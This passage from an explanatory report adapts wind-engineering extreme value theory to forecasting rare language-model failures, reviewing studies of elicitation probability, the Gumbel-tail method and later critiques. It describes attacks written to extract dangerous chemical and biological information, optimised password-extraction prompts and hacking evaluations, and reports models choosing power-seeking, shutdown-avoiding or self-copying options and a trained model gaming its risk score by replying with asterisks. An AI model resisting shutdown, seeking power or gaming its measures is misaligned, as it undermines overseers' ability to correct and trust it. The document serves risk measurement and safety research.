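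Extreme value theory assumes less because it estimates the tail's shape from the data, but most of the reduction in the observations needed then disappears. For a heavy tail and probabilities of one in a million or more, the group found that fitting the generalized Pareto distribution took more observations than counting, even when the data came from that distribution. In another experiment, the data approached that distribution only gradually, as real data do. Even with more than a billion observations, the estimate of a one-in-a-million probability was off by more than 10%.

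Errors can be far larger than 10%, an amount that would hardly matter for a safety margin, where the right order of magnitude is often enough. In the group's simplest example, the observations have a mean of 10 and a variance of 2. A normal distribution puts the probability of a value above 16.3 at about 4 in a million. A generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the same data gives a probability about 1,000 times higher.

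Counting is therefore the better method for an AI developer wherever failures are common enough to appear in testing. A company that can run 500 million relevant test queries should count its one-in-a-million failures rather than estimate their rate from a model of the tail. For failures too rare to appear in any affordable test, the estimate depends heavily on which tail the analyst assumes. The public record doesn't contain enough data to make that choice. It consists of fewer than 2,000 incidents in the AI Incident Database, from hundreds of different systems, with no exposure figures and, for most of them, no measured loss.

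## Can the worst behaviour in deployment be forecast from a small evaluation?

Even a calm day provides useful wind data, because every gust has a speed. A test that only marks an AI system's answers as failures or successes provides less information. If 1,000 queries produce no failures, all 1,000 results look the same. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead give every query a number. Most of them work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Their method is the closest existing counterpart to the extrapolation behind a wind map. They fit a straight line to the ten riskiest queries in a small evaluation and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

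### Elicitation probability

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at ordinary settings picks each token partly at random. The same query can therefore produce a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. A query's elicitation probability p is the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour.

Suppose one query has a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing a harmful answer and another has a 1 in a billion chance. A tester who asks each once will almost certainly see two refusals, although the first query is 100,000 times as risky. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that testing a query once often misses this kind of risk. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When the model always chose the most likely next token, 1.6% of the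 requests drew a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests drew at least one.

There are two ways to measure p. The first is to take one fixed piece of text and multiply the probabilities the model gives each token. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 10%, 50% and 20%, its p is 1%. This takes little compute, but it ignores every other wording of the same answer. The second is to sample many answers and count the failures, which covers all wordings but takes far more compute when p is small. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls plain sampling infeasible for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, and several groups are working on estimates that need less compute.

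Once every query has a p, the terms used for wind also apply to queries. The number of queries, n, replaces the return period, and the return level is the p that one query in n reaches or exceeds.

### The Gumbel-tail method

In an evaluation of 1,000 queries, the top 1% might have a p of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% a p of at least 10⁻⁴. In this example, a tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the highest p by 100. If that pattern continued, the riskiest of 100,000 queries would have a p of 1, and the riskiest of a million would have a p of 100, which is impossible.

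Jones and colleagues avoid this by converting each p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural. As p rises from 0 to 1, −log p falls from infinity to 0, and the score rises from minus infinity to plus infinity. So a line on this scale always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, however far it is extended.

The forecast then takes five steps:

1. Calculate the score of each of the m evaluation queries and rank them from the highest down.
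2. Keep the ten highest. Give the i-th highest the plotting position i/(m + 1), which estimates the share of all queries that score above it. (Jones and colleagues do not state their plotting position. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, inferred it from a published plot.)
3. Fit a straight line, log(share above) = a × score + b, by least squares. The slope a is negative.
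4. For n deployment queries, set the share to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives −(log n + b)/a.
5. Convert the score back with p = exp(−exp(−score)).

This is the Gumbel return level for long return periods, with −1/a as the scale. Each tenfold increase in queries adds the same amount to the score, so it divides −log p by a constant factor. In the example, that factor is 1.5, because −log p falls from 13.8 for the top 1% to 9.2 for the top 0.1%. The table extrapolates the line. Its last column is the chance of at least one failure if each query gets one answer.

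| Number of queries | −log p of the riskiest query | Score | p of the riskiest query | Chance of any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | −1.00 | 6.5% | 74% |

With one answer per query, the evaluation would almost certainly have found no failures, and the rule of three would have put the failure rate below 1 in 333. The line gives an average rate of about 1.3 per million. A developer would need millions of answers to estimate a rate that low by counting failures.

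The forecast depends on a strong assumption about the shape of the tail. The ten highest scores in an evaluation of m queries run from the top 10/(m + 1) of queries to the top 1/(m + 1), so the line is always fitted to a single tenfold range of exposure. Forecasting for a million queries from 1,000 extends the line over three more tenfold ranges. For wind, a line fitted to 49 annual maxima reaches the 700-year gust by extending beyond the data by only about half the range they cover.

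Small changes in the highest scores therefore matter a good deal. If the top 0.1% in the example had reached 10⁻³·⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for the riskiest of a million queries would be 20% instead of 6.5%. At 10⁻⁴·⁵ it would be 1.3%. (A fit to ten points is steadier than this line through two, but the highest point still has a lot of influence.)

The scores follow a straight line only if they have a Gumbel tail, one of the three kinds that extreme value theory allows. Jones and colleagues use an analogy with training to explain why they should have one. The logarithm of a language model's average error on new text falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of the computation used to train it rises. Looking for the riskiest of n queries is also a kind of optimisation, in which each extra query is one more step, so it may follow a similar law. They present this as intuition,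 and it doesn't prove that the tail is Gumbel. They set the tail shape parameter to zero by assumption, as the analysts who made the US wind maps did.

### Three forecasts from one line

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities, which answer different questions.

- The *worst-query risk* is the highest p among n deployment queries. It shows how well the most effective attack will work if the attacker can repeat it. In the example it is 6.5% for a million queries.
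- The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose p exceeds some threshold, and it comes from reading the line in the other direction. In the example, one query in about 2.6 million has a p above 10%. A service with a billion queries a day would receive roughly 380 of them daily.
- The *aggregate risk* is the chance that at least one of n queries produces a failure when each gets one answer. If the queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ), the same formula as for a building whose risk changes from year to year.

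To calculate the aggregate risk, the group draws a random rank for each deployment query. If the rank is within the evaluation's range, they use the p measured there; otherwise they use the line. In the example, the aggregate risk for a million queries is 74%, although no single query is likely to have a p much above 6.5%. About nine-tenths of the risk comes from queries rarer than 1 in 1,000, which an evaluation of 1,000 queries would mostly miss.

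### Tests on requests for dangerous information

For their main test, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about making or handling dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each question, meant to draw out the answer. The researchers removed queries that already contained the answer's key word, then measured p for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

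They split the queries into separate evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, giving extrapolation ratios between 10 and 900. They could also measure p for every deployment query, which let them compare each forecast with the true value. Their benchmark was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the evaluation scores rather than only the ten highest.

The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low. The last two rows come from a separate test, on misaligned choices.

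| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous information: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 1.0 | 4.1 |

For the worst-query risk, the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, and the errors varied widely. The forecast was within one order of magnitude of the true value 72% of the time, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by more than three orders on average. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for a general audience, reports a better figure of 86% within one order, but only for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

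The direction of the errors matters more for safety than their average size. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, and the log-normal fit did so 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues note that an unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so their Gumbel-tail method more often overestimated the risk here, which is the safer error.

The Gumbel-tail method's average error fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 evaluation queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the log-normal fit's error hardly changed. The improvement would be expected if the highest scores in a small evaluation have not yet reached the tail. More data can't help the log-normal fit much, because most of the extra queries are harmless and provide little information about the worst ones.

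For these forecasts, p was the model's chance of producing one particular sentence containing the answer, which was usually tiny even for the riskiest query. To test the behaviour frequency, the group needed larger probabilities. They measured the chance of the answer's key word, given the query and the start of the sentence, and forecast how many queries would raise it above thresholds from 10% to 90%. They made forecasts only for thresholds that, on average, fewer than one query per evaluation set would exceed.

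In that test, the log-normal fit was wrong by a factor of several thousand on average. Averaging the forecasts from many evaluation sets halved the error of the Gumbel-tail method, to about 0.4 orders of magnitude, but barely improved the log-normal fit. At least half of the Gumbel-tail error therefore came from random variation between evaluation sets. The log-normal error was nearly all bias, which averaging can't remove, just as adding short rainfall records did not remove the bias that Patel and Schneider found.

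The aggregate-risk forecasts went up to 500,000 deployment queries. The group had only 100,000 queries per question, so they sampled some more than once, which makes the measured risk slightly too low at the largest sizes. They found that an attacker could become almost certain to get the dangerous sentence at least once, even when no single query produced it reliably.

### Counting any useful answer

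An attacker doesn't care which sentence reveals the information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the group therefore sampled 100 answers to each query, or 500 where very few queries had produced any failures, and measured the share that contained the key word. They used 10,000 queries per question and kept only questions for which none of the queries in a first sample of 100 had a p above 50%.

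The highest values again fell close to a straight line in many but not all cases. For the worst-query risk, the forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that deployment would be no worse than the riskiest query in the evaluation. Where the highest p rose from below 50% in the evaluation to above 50% in deployment, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

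This is a more realistic measure of harm, although a key word is only a rough sign that an answer is useful. The errors are much smaller, but the task was easier. The extrapolation ratio was at most 100, and the probabilities were fairly large, because 100 answers are too few to detect a p far below 1%. When the true value is 60%, there is less room for an error of several orders of magnitude.

### Misaligned choices

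Jones and colleagues also tested behaviour that no user is trying to provoke. Companies adapt a language model to their business with a system prompt, an instruction that precedes every conversation, and an unusual prompt might make the model behave badly. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts, varying in tone and detail, for assistants in 21 fields such as sales, medicine and education.

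The same model answered two-option questions under each system prompt. There were 41 questions about seeking power, 33 about avoiding shutdown and 33 about copying itself or important information elsewhere. In one power-seeking question, a government agency asks for help, and the model can either analyse data for existing policies or create new policies that reshape how the agency governs, which counts as seeking power. Here p is the probability that the model picks the misaligned option, and each system prompt takes the place of a query.

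For single questions, the Gumbel-tail method's forecast of the highest p was off by 0.05 on average (5 percentage points), compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. Its forecasts were too low about 24% of the time, compared with more than 90% for the log-normal fit. But in many of these cases, a system prompt in the evaluation had already made the misaligned option the more likely one, so no forecast was needed. In the remaining cases, the errors were 0.14 for the Gumbel-tail method and 0.18 for the log-normal fit, a much smaller advantage. When the group combined ten questions into one measure of a trait, the average errors were 0.07 for the Gumbel-tail method and 0.06 for the log-normal fit.

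The behaviour-frequency forecasts were more useful. They estimated how rare a system prompt has to be before it leads the model to make a misaligned choice, using only evaluation sets in which the model had made no such choice. They were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the log-normal fit.

The questions were artificial, and Jones and colleagues caution that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does in open-ended work. The test shows that a tail can be regular even when no one is attacking the model, but it doesn't show whether the same holds for an agent with access to real systems.

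### Choosing where to search for failures

A forecast can also help a developer plan further testing. For example, a team looking for the most dangerous query it can find on a fixed budget can have a cheap model write many queries or an expensive model write fewer but better ones. Jones and colleagues took a small sample from Claude 3.5 Haiku and another from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and used the lines to predict which model would find the higher p with the whole budget.

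Over 223 combinations of sample size, budget and price, the forecast chose correctly 63% of the time. Always choosing the model that won more often would have been right 54% of the time. When the choice mattered more, because the two results differed by more than two orders of magnitude, the forecast was right 79% of the time. The group noticed that the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated. Part of this bias may cancel out when two models are compared, but it would not cancel out in a safety margin.

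### Extreme errors in numerical predictions

Extreme value theory has also been applied to machine learning models that predict numbers, where every error already has a numerical size. Michelucci and Venturini (2025), in *New Statistical Framework for Extreme Error Probability in High-Stakes Domains*, repeatedly split a dataset at random, each time fitting a model to 80% of it and recording the largest error on the other 20%. They then fitted a generalized extreme value distribution to these largest errors, as an analyst would to annual maximum gusts.

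One model predicted life expectancy from health statistics, using 1,853 observations. Its average error was 2.8 years, but the reported limit on its largest error, set to cover 95% of cases, was 25.6 years. For a model predicting disease progression in 442 people with diabetes, the average error was 44.9 points and the corresponding limit was 177.2. In both cases, the average error is a poor guide to the largest error.

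The life-expectancy figure also shows how easy it is to get the sign of the tail shape parameter wrong. The estimated shape was −0.296, which means the tail is bounded. With the paper's other parameters, this shape gives a 95% limit of 21.3 years and a largest possible error of 23.5 years. The published figure of 25.6 years is what the formula gives for a shape of +0.296.

This approach describes the largest error in a test set of the same size as those already drawn, so it doesn't forecast the largest error under the greater exposure of deployment. The random splits also reuse the same observations, so one badly predicted country can supply the maximum repeatedly. The maxima are therefore not independent, whereas annual gusts roughly are. Michelucci and Venturini warn that small datasets make the estimates less reliable and that the errors may change when new data differ from old.

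### Limits and tests on newer models

Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of at most three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would mean measuring a billion queries. They expect the method to reach such scales with "slightly more extrapolation on the log-log plot". But going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending a line fitted over one order of magnitude across six more, which is twice as far on that plot as their longest test.

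They also assumed that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. In practice, attackers adapt to the model and users find new uses for it.

Their forecasts had no uncertainty estimates, which they list as future work. The commentary to ASCE 7 gives a standard error for each mapped wind speed, though it covers only part of the uncertainty. A developer who reads 6.5% off the fitted line in the worked example has no standard error for it, and a modest change in one evaluation score could have moved the forecast to 1.3% or 20%.

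The models are now old. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude 3.5 Haiku retired in February 2026 and Claude 3 Haiku in April 2026. Anthropic had scheduled Claude 3.5 Sonnet to retire in October 2025.

Two groups have since tried related forecasts on newer open models. Angell and colleagues object that Jones and colleagues mostly used a hand-written sentence as a stand-in for harm. Angell and colleagues instead estimated the probability of any harmful answer for 7,725 paraphrases of 309 harmful requests. They used 30% of the paraphrases to predict how likely the riskiest of a given number of new ones was to exceed various thresholds, and the predictions agreed well with the remaining 70%. This supports using p to measure risk, but it is a weak test of extrapolation. The forecasts used the observed distribution without extending its tail, the deployment set was little more than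 twice the size of the evaluation set, and the random split put paraphrases of the same request in both sets.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the Gumbel-tail method on a game in which prompts are meant to make a model reveal a secret password, because repeating the experiment on dangerous substances would have required releasing potentially dangerous material. They designed the game so that the forecast would usually be too low. They also ran a test on real prompts labelled as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. For each prompt, p was the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They ran the test on eleven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

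The forecast was too low for all eleven, and model size made no clear difference. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast for the riskiest of 2,050 prompts, based on 250 others, was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. The larger set had only about eight times as many prompts, whereas estimating a 700-year gust from 50 years of wind data means extrapolating by a factor of 14. Both sets of prompts came from one random split, so a change in users can't explain the error either.

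## Why do such forecasts miss the worst failures?

The forecasts for toxic prompts were too low even though the evaluation and deployment prompts came from the same source. The Gumbel-tail method forecasts by extending a line through the ten highest risk scores. To explain such errors, Schwarzer and Niekum divide the method's error into random noise, curvature of the tail, and the absence of a rare kind of prompt from the evaluation. Noise usually makes the forecast too high, curvature can push it either way, and a missing kind of prompt always makes it too low.

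### The decomposition

Let q(y) be the score that one query in e^y exceeds, so that q(ln n) is the score that one query in n exceeds. If the tail is exactly straight, q rises at a constant rate. For an evaluation of m queries and a deployment of n,

forecast − highest deployment score = T + C − G + remainder

where

- T = q′(ln m) × Z is the noise. The slope q′(ln m) measures how much the score rises when queries become 2.7 times rarer, at the edge of what the evaluation covers. Z is a random number whose distribution depends on the fitting method and the extrapolation ratio n/m. It is the same for every model.
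- C is proportional to −q″(ln m), the rate at which the slope changes there. It is zero for a straight tail.
- G is the amount by which the rare kind's highest score exceeds the highest score of all other deployment queries. It is never negative, and it applies when the deployment contains the rare kind and the evaluation doesn't.

The remainder is negligible when the tail is nearly straight, but it can be as large as the noise when the tail has an upper limit or follows a power law.

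### Noise and plotting positions

Even if the tail is perfectly straight, the forecast has an error, because nobody knows exactly how rare the highest evaluation scores are. The standard plotting position treats the highest of 44 scores as a 1-in-45 event. That is the correct average probability, but the line uses the logarithm of the probability, and the average logarithm corresponds to an event of about 1 in 79. The highest point is therefore plotted too close to the rest of the data, which makes the line too steep.

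The resulting bias grows with the extrapolation ratio. The table shows this bias for a line through ten points, and the last column converts it into exposure. At a ratio of 100, the average forecast equals the highest score one should expect from 4.6 times as many queries as the forecast covers.

| Extrapolation ratio | Average bias (multiples of the slope) | Equivalent increase in the number of queries |
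|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 1.3 times |
| 10 | 0.79 | 2.2 times |
| 100 | 1.53 | 4.6 times |
| 1,000 | 2.26 | 9.6 times |

This may partly explain why Jones and colleagues underestimated the worst-query risk only 34% of the time, and why their forecasts tended to be higher the further they extrapolated.

An earlier version of *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* calls this bias toward overestimation "the safety-favorable direction". The later version more cautiously argues that an overestimate isn't a reliable safety margin if its size depends on the extrapolation ratio and the shape of the tail, and that developers can instead forecast accurately and then add a margin they choose.

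The scatter in the forecasts is also larger than their bias. With 44 evaluation queries and 891 deployment queries, the bias is 1.0 times the slope and the standard deviation is about 3.1 times the slope. An error of one standard deviation has the same effect as misjudging the number of deployment queries by a factor of about 20, so many individual forecasts will be too low even when the tail is straight.

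Other plotting positions, which Gringorten derived in 1963 for Gumbel-distributed data, remove nearly all of the bias here, and Schwarzer and Niekum derive positions that remove it exactly. Most of the scatter remains, however. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, at these sample sizes, no forecast that shifts and scales with the ten highest scores could reduce the average squared noise by more than about half.

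### Curvature

The curvature term in AI forecasts corresponds to the disputed shape of the wind tail. A straight-line forecast is too high if scores rise more and more slowly as queries become rarer, and too low if they rise faster and faster. Yeo, Simiu and Lin (2012), in *Estimation of Hurricane Wind Speed Probabilities*, found that the distributions that best fit hurricane winds typically have an upper limit, in which case a Gumbel line would be too high.

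A larger evaluation helps with some tails, such as normal and log-normal ones, which look straighter further out, so their curvature term gradually becomes small compared with the noise. A developer can also fit a generalized Pareto distribution, which allows the tail to bend, but this doesn't account for kinds of prompts missing from the evaluation.

### The missing kind of prompt

Schwarzer and Niekum designed their password game to study this. Most of the prompts that try to extract the password come from four families of moderately effective attacks. The other 0.32% end in a string of text that a search algorithm optimised to make the model leak the password.

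Let ε be the share of dangerous prompts. The chance that an evaluation of m prompts contains none of them while a deployment of n contains at least one is

(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^n]

With ε = 0.0032, an evaluation of 44 prompts contains 0.14 dangerous prompts on average and none at all 87% of the time. A deployment of 891 contains 2.9 on average and at least one 94% of the time. Multiplying the two gives 82%. (In the experiment itself the chance was slightly higher, because each pool of 935 prompts held exactly three dangerous ones, and any that the evaluation missed went into the deployment set.)

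In those cases, the ten highest evaluation scores all come from ordinary attacks. Even if they lie on a straight line that predicts the worst ordinary attack well, the line contains no information about optimised attacks.

The same thing happens with a wind record that contains no hurricane. Suppose ordinary storms at a coastal site have the same distribution as at the first invented station, with a 700-year gust of 112 mph. Hurricanes also hit the site once in 200 years on average, and half of them bring gusts above 130 mph. A 40-year record has an 82% chance of containing no hurricane, while a 700-year period has a 97% chance of containing at least one. Hurricane gusts above 130 mph come once in 400 years on average, so the true 700-year gust must be higher than 130 mph. A forecast from a record without hurricanes is therefore more than 18 mph too low, however well the ordinary storms fit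 the line. In the decomposition, G is the difference between the hurricane's gust and the strongest gust from any other storm.

This differs from the earlier example, where the record included both thunderstorms and large weather systems and the mistake was to fit a single distribution to both. Separating the storm types can't help if the record is missing one of them.

Wind engineers know that hurricanes exist, so they can use other sources of information about them, such as the simulated hurricanes behind the US maps. Emanuel and Jagger (2010) point out that even the historical record contains few of the most intense landfalling hurricanes, and that analysts usually estimate their return periods by extending a fit to weaker storms. They instead use the much larger record of storms over the open ocean, assuming that a hurricane makes landfall at a random point in its life over the ocean.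 An AI developer can do something similar for a known type of attack, but an attack that nobody has thought of is harder to deal with.

Testing on realistic prompts only partly solves the problem. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulation of deployment, which uses such prompts, loses resolution once a behaviour is rare enough.

The evaluation in Angell and colleagues' test was very unlikely to miss a whole kind of harmful request. Each request had 25 paraphrases, and the evaluation included 30% of all paraphrases, so the chance that it included none for a given request was 0.7²⁵, or about 1 in 7,500.

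### When a few rare cases do appear

In the password game, an evaluation would need about 935 prompts to have a 95% chance of containing at least one optimised attack. But one is not enough, because a single very high score among the ten points can tilt the whole line, as one gust did at the station between Atlanta and Birmingham. The evaluation would need well over 3,000 prompts for all ten points to come from optimised attacks.

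Engineers who study software timing also face this problem. A car's control program must finish its calculations in time, so the engineers time many runs and use extreme value theory to estimate a running time that the program will almost never exceed. But on a modern chip, a program may occasionally run in a different mode, for instance when several programs compete for memory. The longest running times may then come from a distribution that contributes very few of the measurements.

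*Detecting Low-Density Mixtures in High-Quantile Tails for pWCET Estimation* (Manau, Vilardell and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the danger with synthetic data in which 99% of the values average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and 1% average 20 with a standard deviation of 3. The sample passed standard tests, but the automatically chosen threshold was too low, so the tail included values from both groups. The gap between the groups gave the fitted generalized Pareto distribution a falsely heavy tail, and its limits for rare events were more than three times too high. An exponential fit gave limits that were too low.

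Their method, TailID, looks for the point at which the tail changes:

1. Choose a threshold for the tail, and set aside the highest 5% or so of the values above it.
2. Estimate the tail shape parameter from the remaining values, with a 99.99% confidence interval.
3. Put the values back one at a time, starting with the lowest, and estimate the shape again each time.
4. If the new estimate falls outside the previous interval, mark that value and all higher ones as a possible separate group.

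If the method marks no values, the engineers keep the original fit. If it marks more than about 40, they fit the tail to those values alone. If it marks some, but fewer than that, they collect more data, and if they can't get enough, they make no prediction.

The group tried this on 2,790 random combinations of small programs on a chip for cars. Only 39 passed the standard statistical tests. TailID marked more than 40 values in 25 of these, fewer in nine, and none in five. Hidden mixtures may be less common than these counts suggest, because the method could also mark values from an ordinary Gumbel-type tail. The standard error in the group's interval is the estimated shape divided by the square root of the number of values, so the interval becomes extremely narrow when the shape is close to zero.

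TailID can only detect a group that is already in the data. If optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts, collecting 40 of them would take 12,500 prompts.

### Real prompts

The password game includes a rare and dangerous kind of prompt by design, whereas the real toxic prompts were not designed to contain one. Schwarzer and Niekum drew on 85,601 prompts for the toxic-prompt test, in which the score reflects the chance that a reply begins with an offensive word. They used 44 prompts to make forecasts for deployments of various sizes, and repeated each forecast 200 times with new random samples.

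For each of the eleven models, the median forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. The table shows how many times higher the actual worst probability was than the forecast at the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest off.

| Model family | Parameters | Actual probability divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion | 8, 46, 26, 26, 28 and 19 |
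| Gemma 3 | 0.27, 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion | 55, 5, 34, 160 and 246 |

These are worst cases, so the typical error was smaller. The test also doesn't show whether curvature or a missing kind of prompt caused the errors.

Forecasts can also be too high. In a separate analysis of the smallest Qwen3 model, using a similar measure of offensive words, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts but too high with 5,000 or 25,000. For answer length and an automatic toxicity rating, the average forecast was too high at all three evaluation sizes. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest that these scores approach an upper limit beyond the range of the evaluation, so the forecast line keeps rising where the real tail flattens. A developer therefore can't assume the error always has the same sign, or correct it with one standard factor.

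### Training a model to be forecastable

If a model's scores on common prompts say little about its scores on rare ones, no forecasting method can predict the rare ones from the common ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. At each step of training, they

1. split a large set of prompts at random into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set;
2. fit the line to the highest evaluation scores and forecast the highest deployment scores;
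3. adjust the model slightly to reduce the squared error of the forecasts, with a penalty for changing its ordinary behaviour.

The simplest way for a model to reduce this error may be to become more vulnerable to ordinary attacks, since the forecast would be accurate if they worked nearly as well as optimised ones. This happened in an early version of the training, which used the same split throughout. The squared forecast error for new passwords fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%.

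A safeguard blocks the part of each adjustment that would make a prompt riskier. In the early version, it made the model much safer but raised the forecast error to 6.4. With a new random split at every step and longer training, both the risk and the error fell. The safeguard can still fail because all prompts share the same model, so an adjustment that lowers one prompt's risk can raise another's.

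They compared the method with training that only lowers the risk, and with using past errors to correct the original model's forecasts. Each number in the table is the factor by which the squared error fell on new passwords, mazes or sets of prompts.

| Test | Training for forecastability | Training only to lower risk | Correcting the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password game | about 60 | less than 6 | less than 6 |
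| Gridworld | 14 | 15 | 6 |
| Toxic prompts | 3.2 | – | – |

In the password game, the forecast's typical error fell from a factor of about 57 to about 1.8. Both kinds of training made the most dangerous prompt about 40 orders of magnitude less likely to reveal the password, so the new method improved the forecast but made the model no safer than the other training did.

The gridworld is a small maze in which a software agent must reach a goal. About 0.15% of the layouts are full of traps, so an evaluation of 96 layouts usually includes none of them. Here, ordinary training on the task improved the forecast as much as the new method did. The new method did better only after both were further corrected based on past errors, when the factors were 52 and 26.

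For the toxic prompts, the researchers used a gentler version that keeps the model close to its original behaviour, and they fitted the line to the 50 highest of 250 scores. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. The squared error fell by a factor of 3.2, so the typical error fell by less than half. With a perfectly straight tail and a similar spread of scores, the squared error would have fallen by a factor of only about six, because the noise would remain.

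An earlier attempt on toxic prompts shows how a risk score can stop measuring what matters. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the squared error fell more than 100-fold in every run. But when the researchers gave one of the trained models 16 ordinary prompts, it produced no usable replies, and most replies from the models they checked this way consisted of asterisks. Starting every reply with an asterisk prevents a model from ever starting with an offensive word. The researchers had applied the penalty for changing ordinary behaviour at the wrong point in the reply, and they don't count these runs as evidence for the method.

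The password score has a similar weakness because it covers only the first token of a reply. A model could learn to reveal the password a few words later. To check, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model before and after training. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, including 170 where the leak came after the first token. The trained model never leaked it. If the replies are independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 2,700 on the trained model's leak rate for such prompts.

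The largest model Schwarzer and Niekum trained had 8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. Their method also requires risk scores for a deployment-sized set of training prompts, so it makes most sense for a developer who will need many later forecasts from small samples. Those training prompts must include the rare kind. They tested new passwords and mazes, but always with the types of attack and trap used in training.

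## Do AI systems and their users hold still enough for extrapolation?

The tests of the Gumbel-tail method used a fixed model and a fixed mix of prompts. In real use both change, and one failure can make others more likely. Extreme value theory assumes a stationary process and independent events, so changes in the model, changes in the prompts, and dependence between failures each need a separate solution.

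### Models change every few months

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks capability by the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the time horizon on METR's largely software-based tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year. By contrast, in the climate projections for US coastal counties, the 50-year wind rises by about 10% over 50 years.

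A longer time horizon need not mean more frequent failures, but it changes the harm a failure can cause. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the hardest network, while its successors GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the number of completed runs as 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 runs give a 95% lower confidence bound of about 78% on the success rate. More runs with GPT-5.6 Sol would only have moved its estimated success rate closer to zero.

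AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so its runs show what the models can do, not how often they would agree to do it. OpenAI tested how often they would agree, using prompts designed to get round a model's refusals on hacking. Sol refused 59% of these requests and Astra refused 91.5%. From Sol to Astra, harmful answers probably became rarer while the damage one of them could do increased. A record of Sol's failures would therefore be a poor guide to how often Astra fails and how severe its failures are.

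However, a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) normally stay fixed after release, which makes a single version more stable than a climate. An analyst can therefore state the risk per deployment instead of per year. An ordinary building has a 7% chance of facing winds above its design speed over 50 years. If a model version answers a billion queries a day for six months and is then retired, its rate of severe failure must stay below about 4 in 10 trillion queries to keep the chance of any such failure below the same 7%.

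A risk limit for each version suits a developer deciding whether to release that version, but the risks of successive versions add up. With a new version every six months and a 7% risk for each, the chance of at least one severe failure in ten years is 1 − 0.93²⁰, or 77%. A regulator would have to set the limit for the whole series of versions.

It also isn't always clear when a new deployment begins. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes a newer checkpoint (a saved stage of training) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which kept the same name. The newer checkpoint completed one of AISI's simulated attacks in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one. Chance could easily explain that difference, but the newer checkpoint also completed an attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before. Developers also change system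 prompts, filters and tools, so a risk stated per deployment needs a rule for which changes end a deployment.

### Fitting a trend

An analyst could let the distribution's parameters change over time, as climate researchers do for wind, instead of starting again with each model. This requires a trend that continues, and trends in AI capability have been hard to determine.

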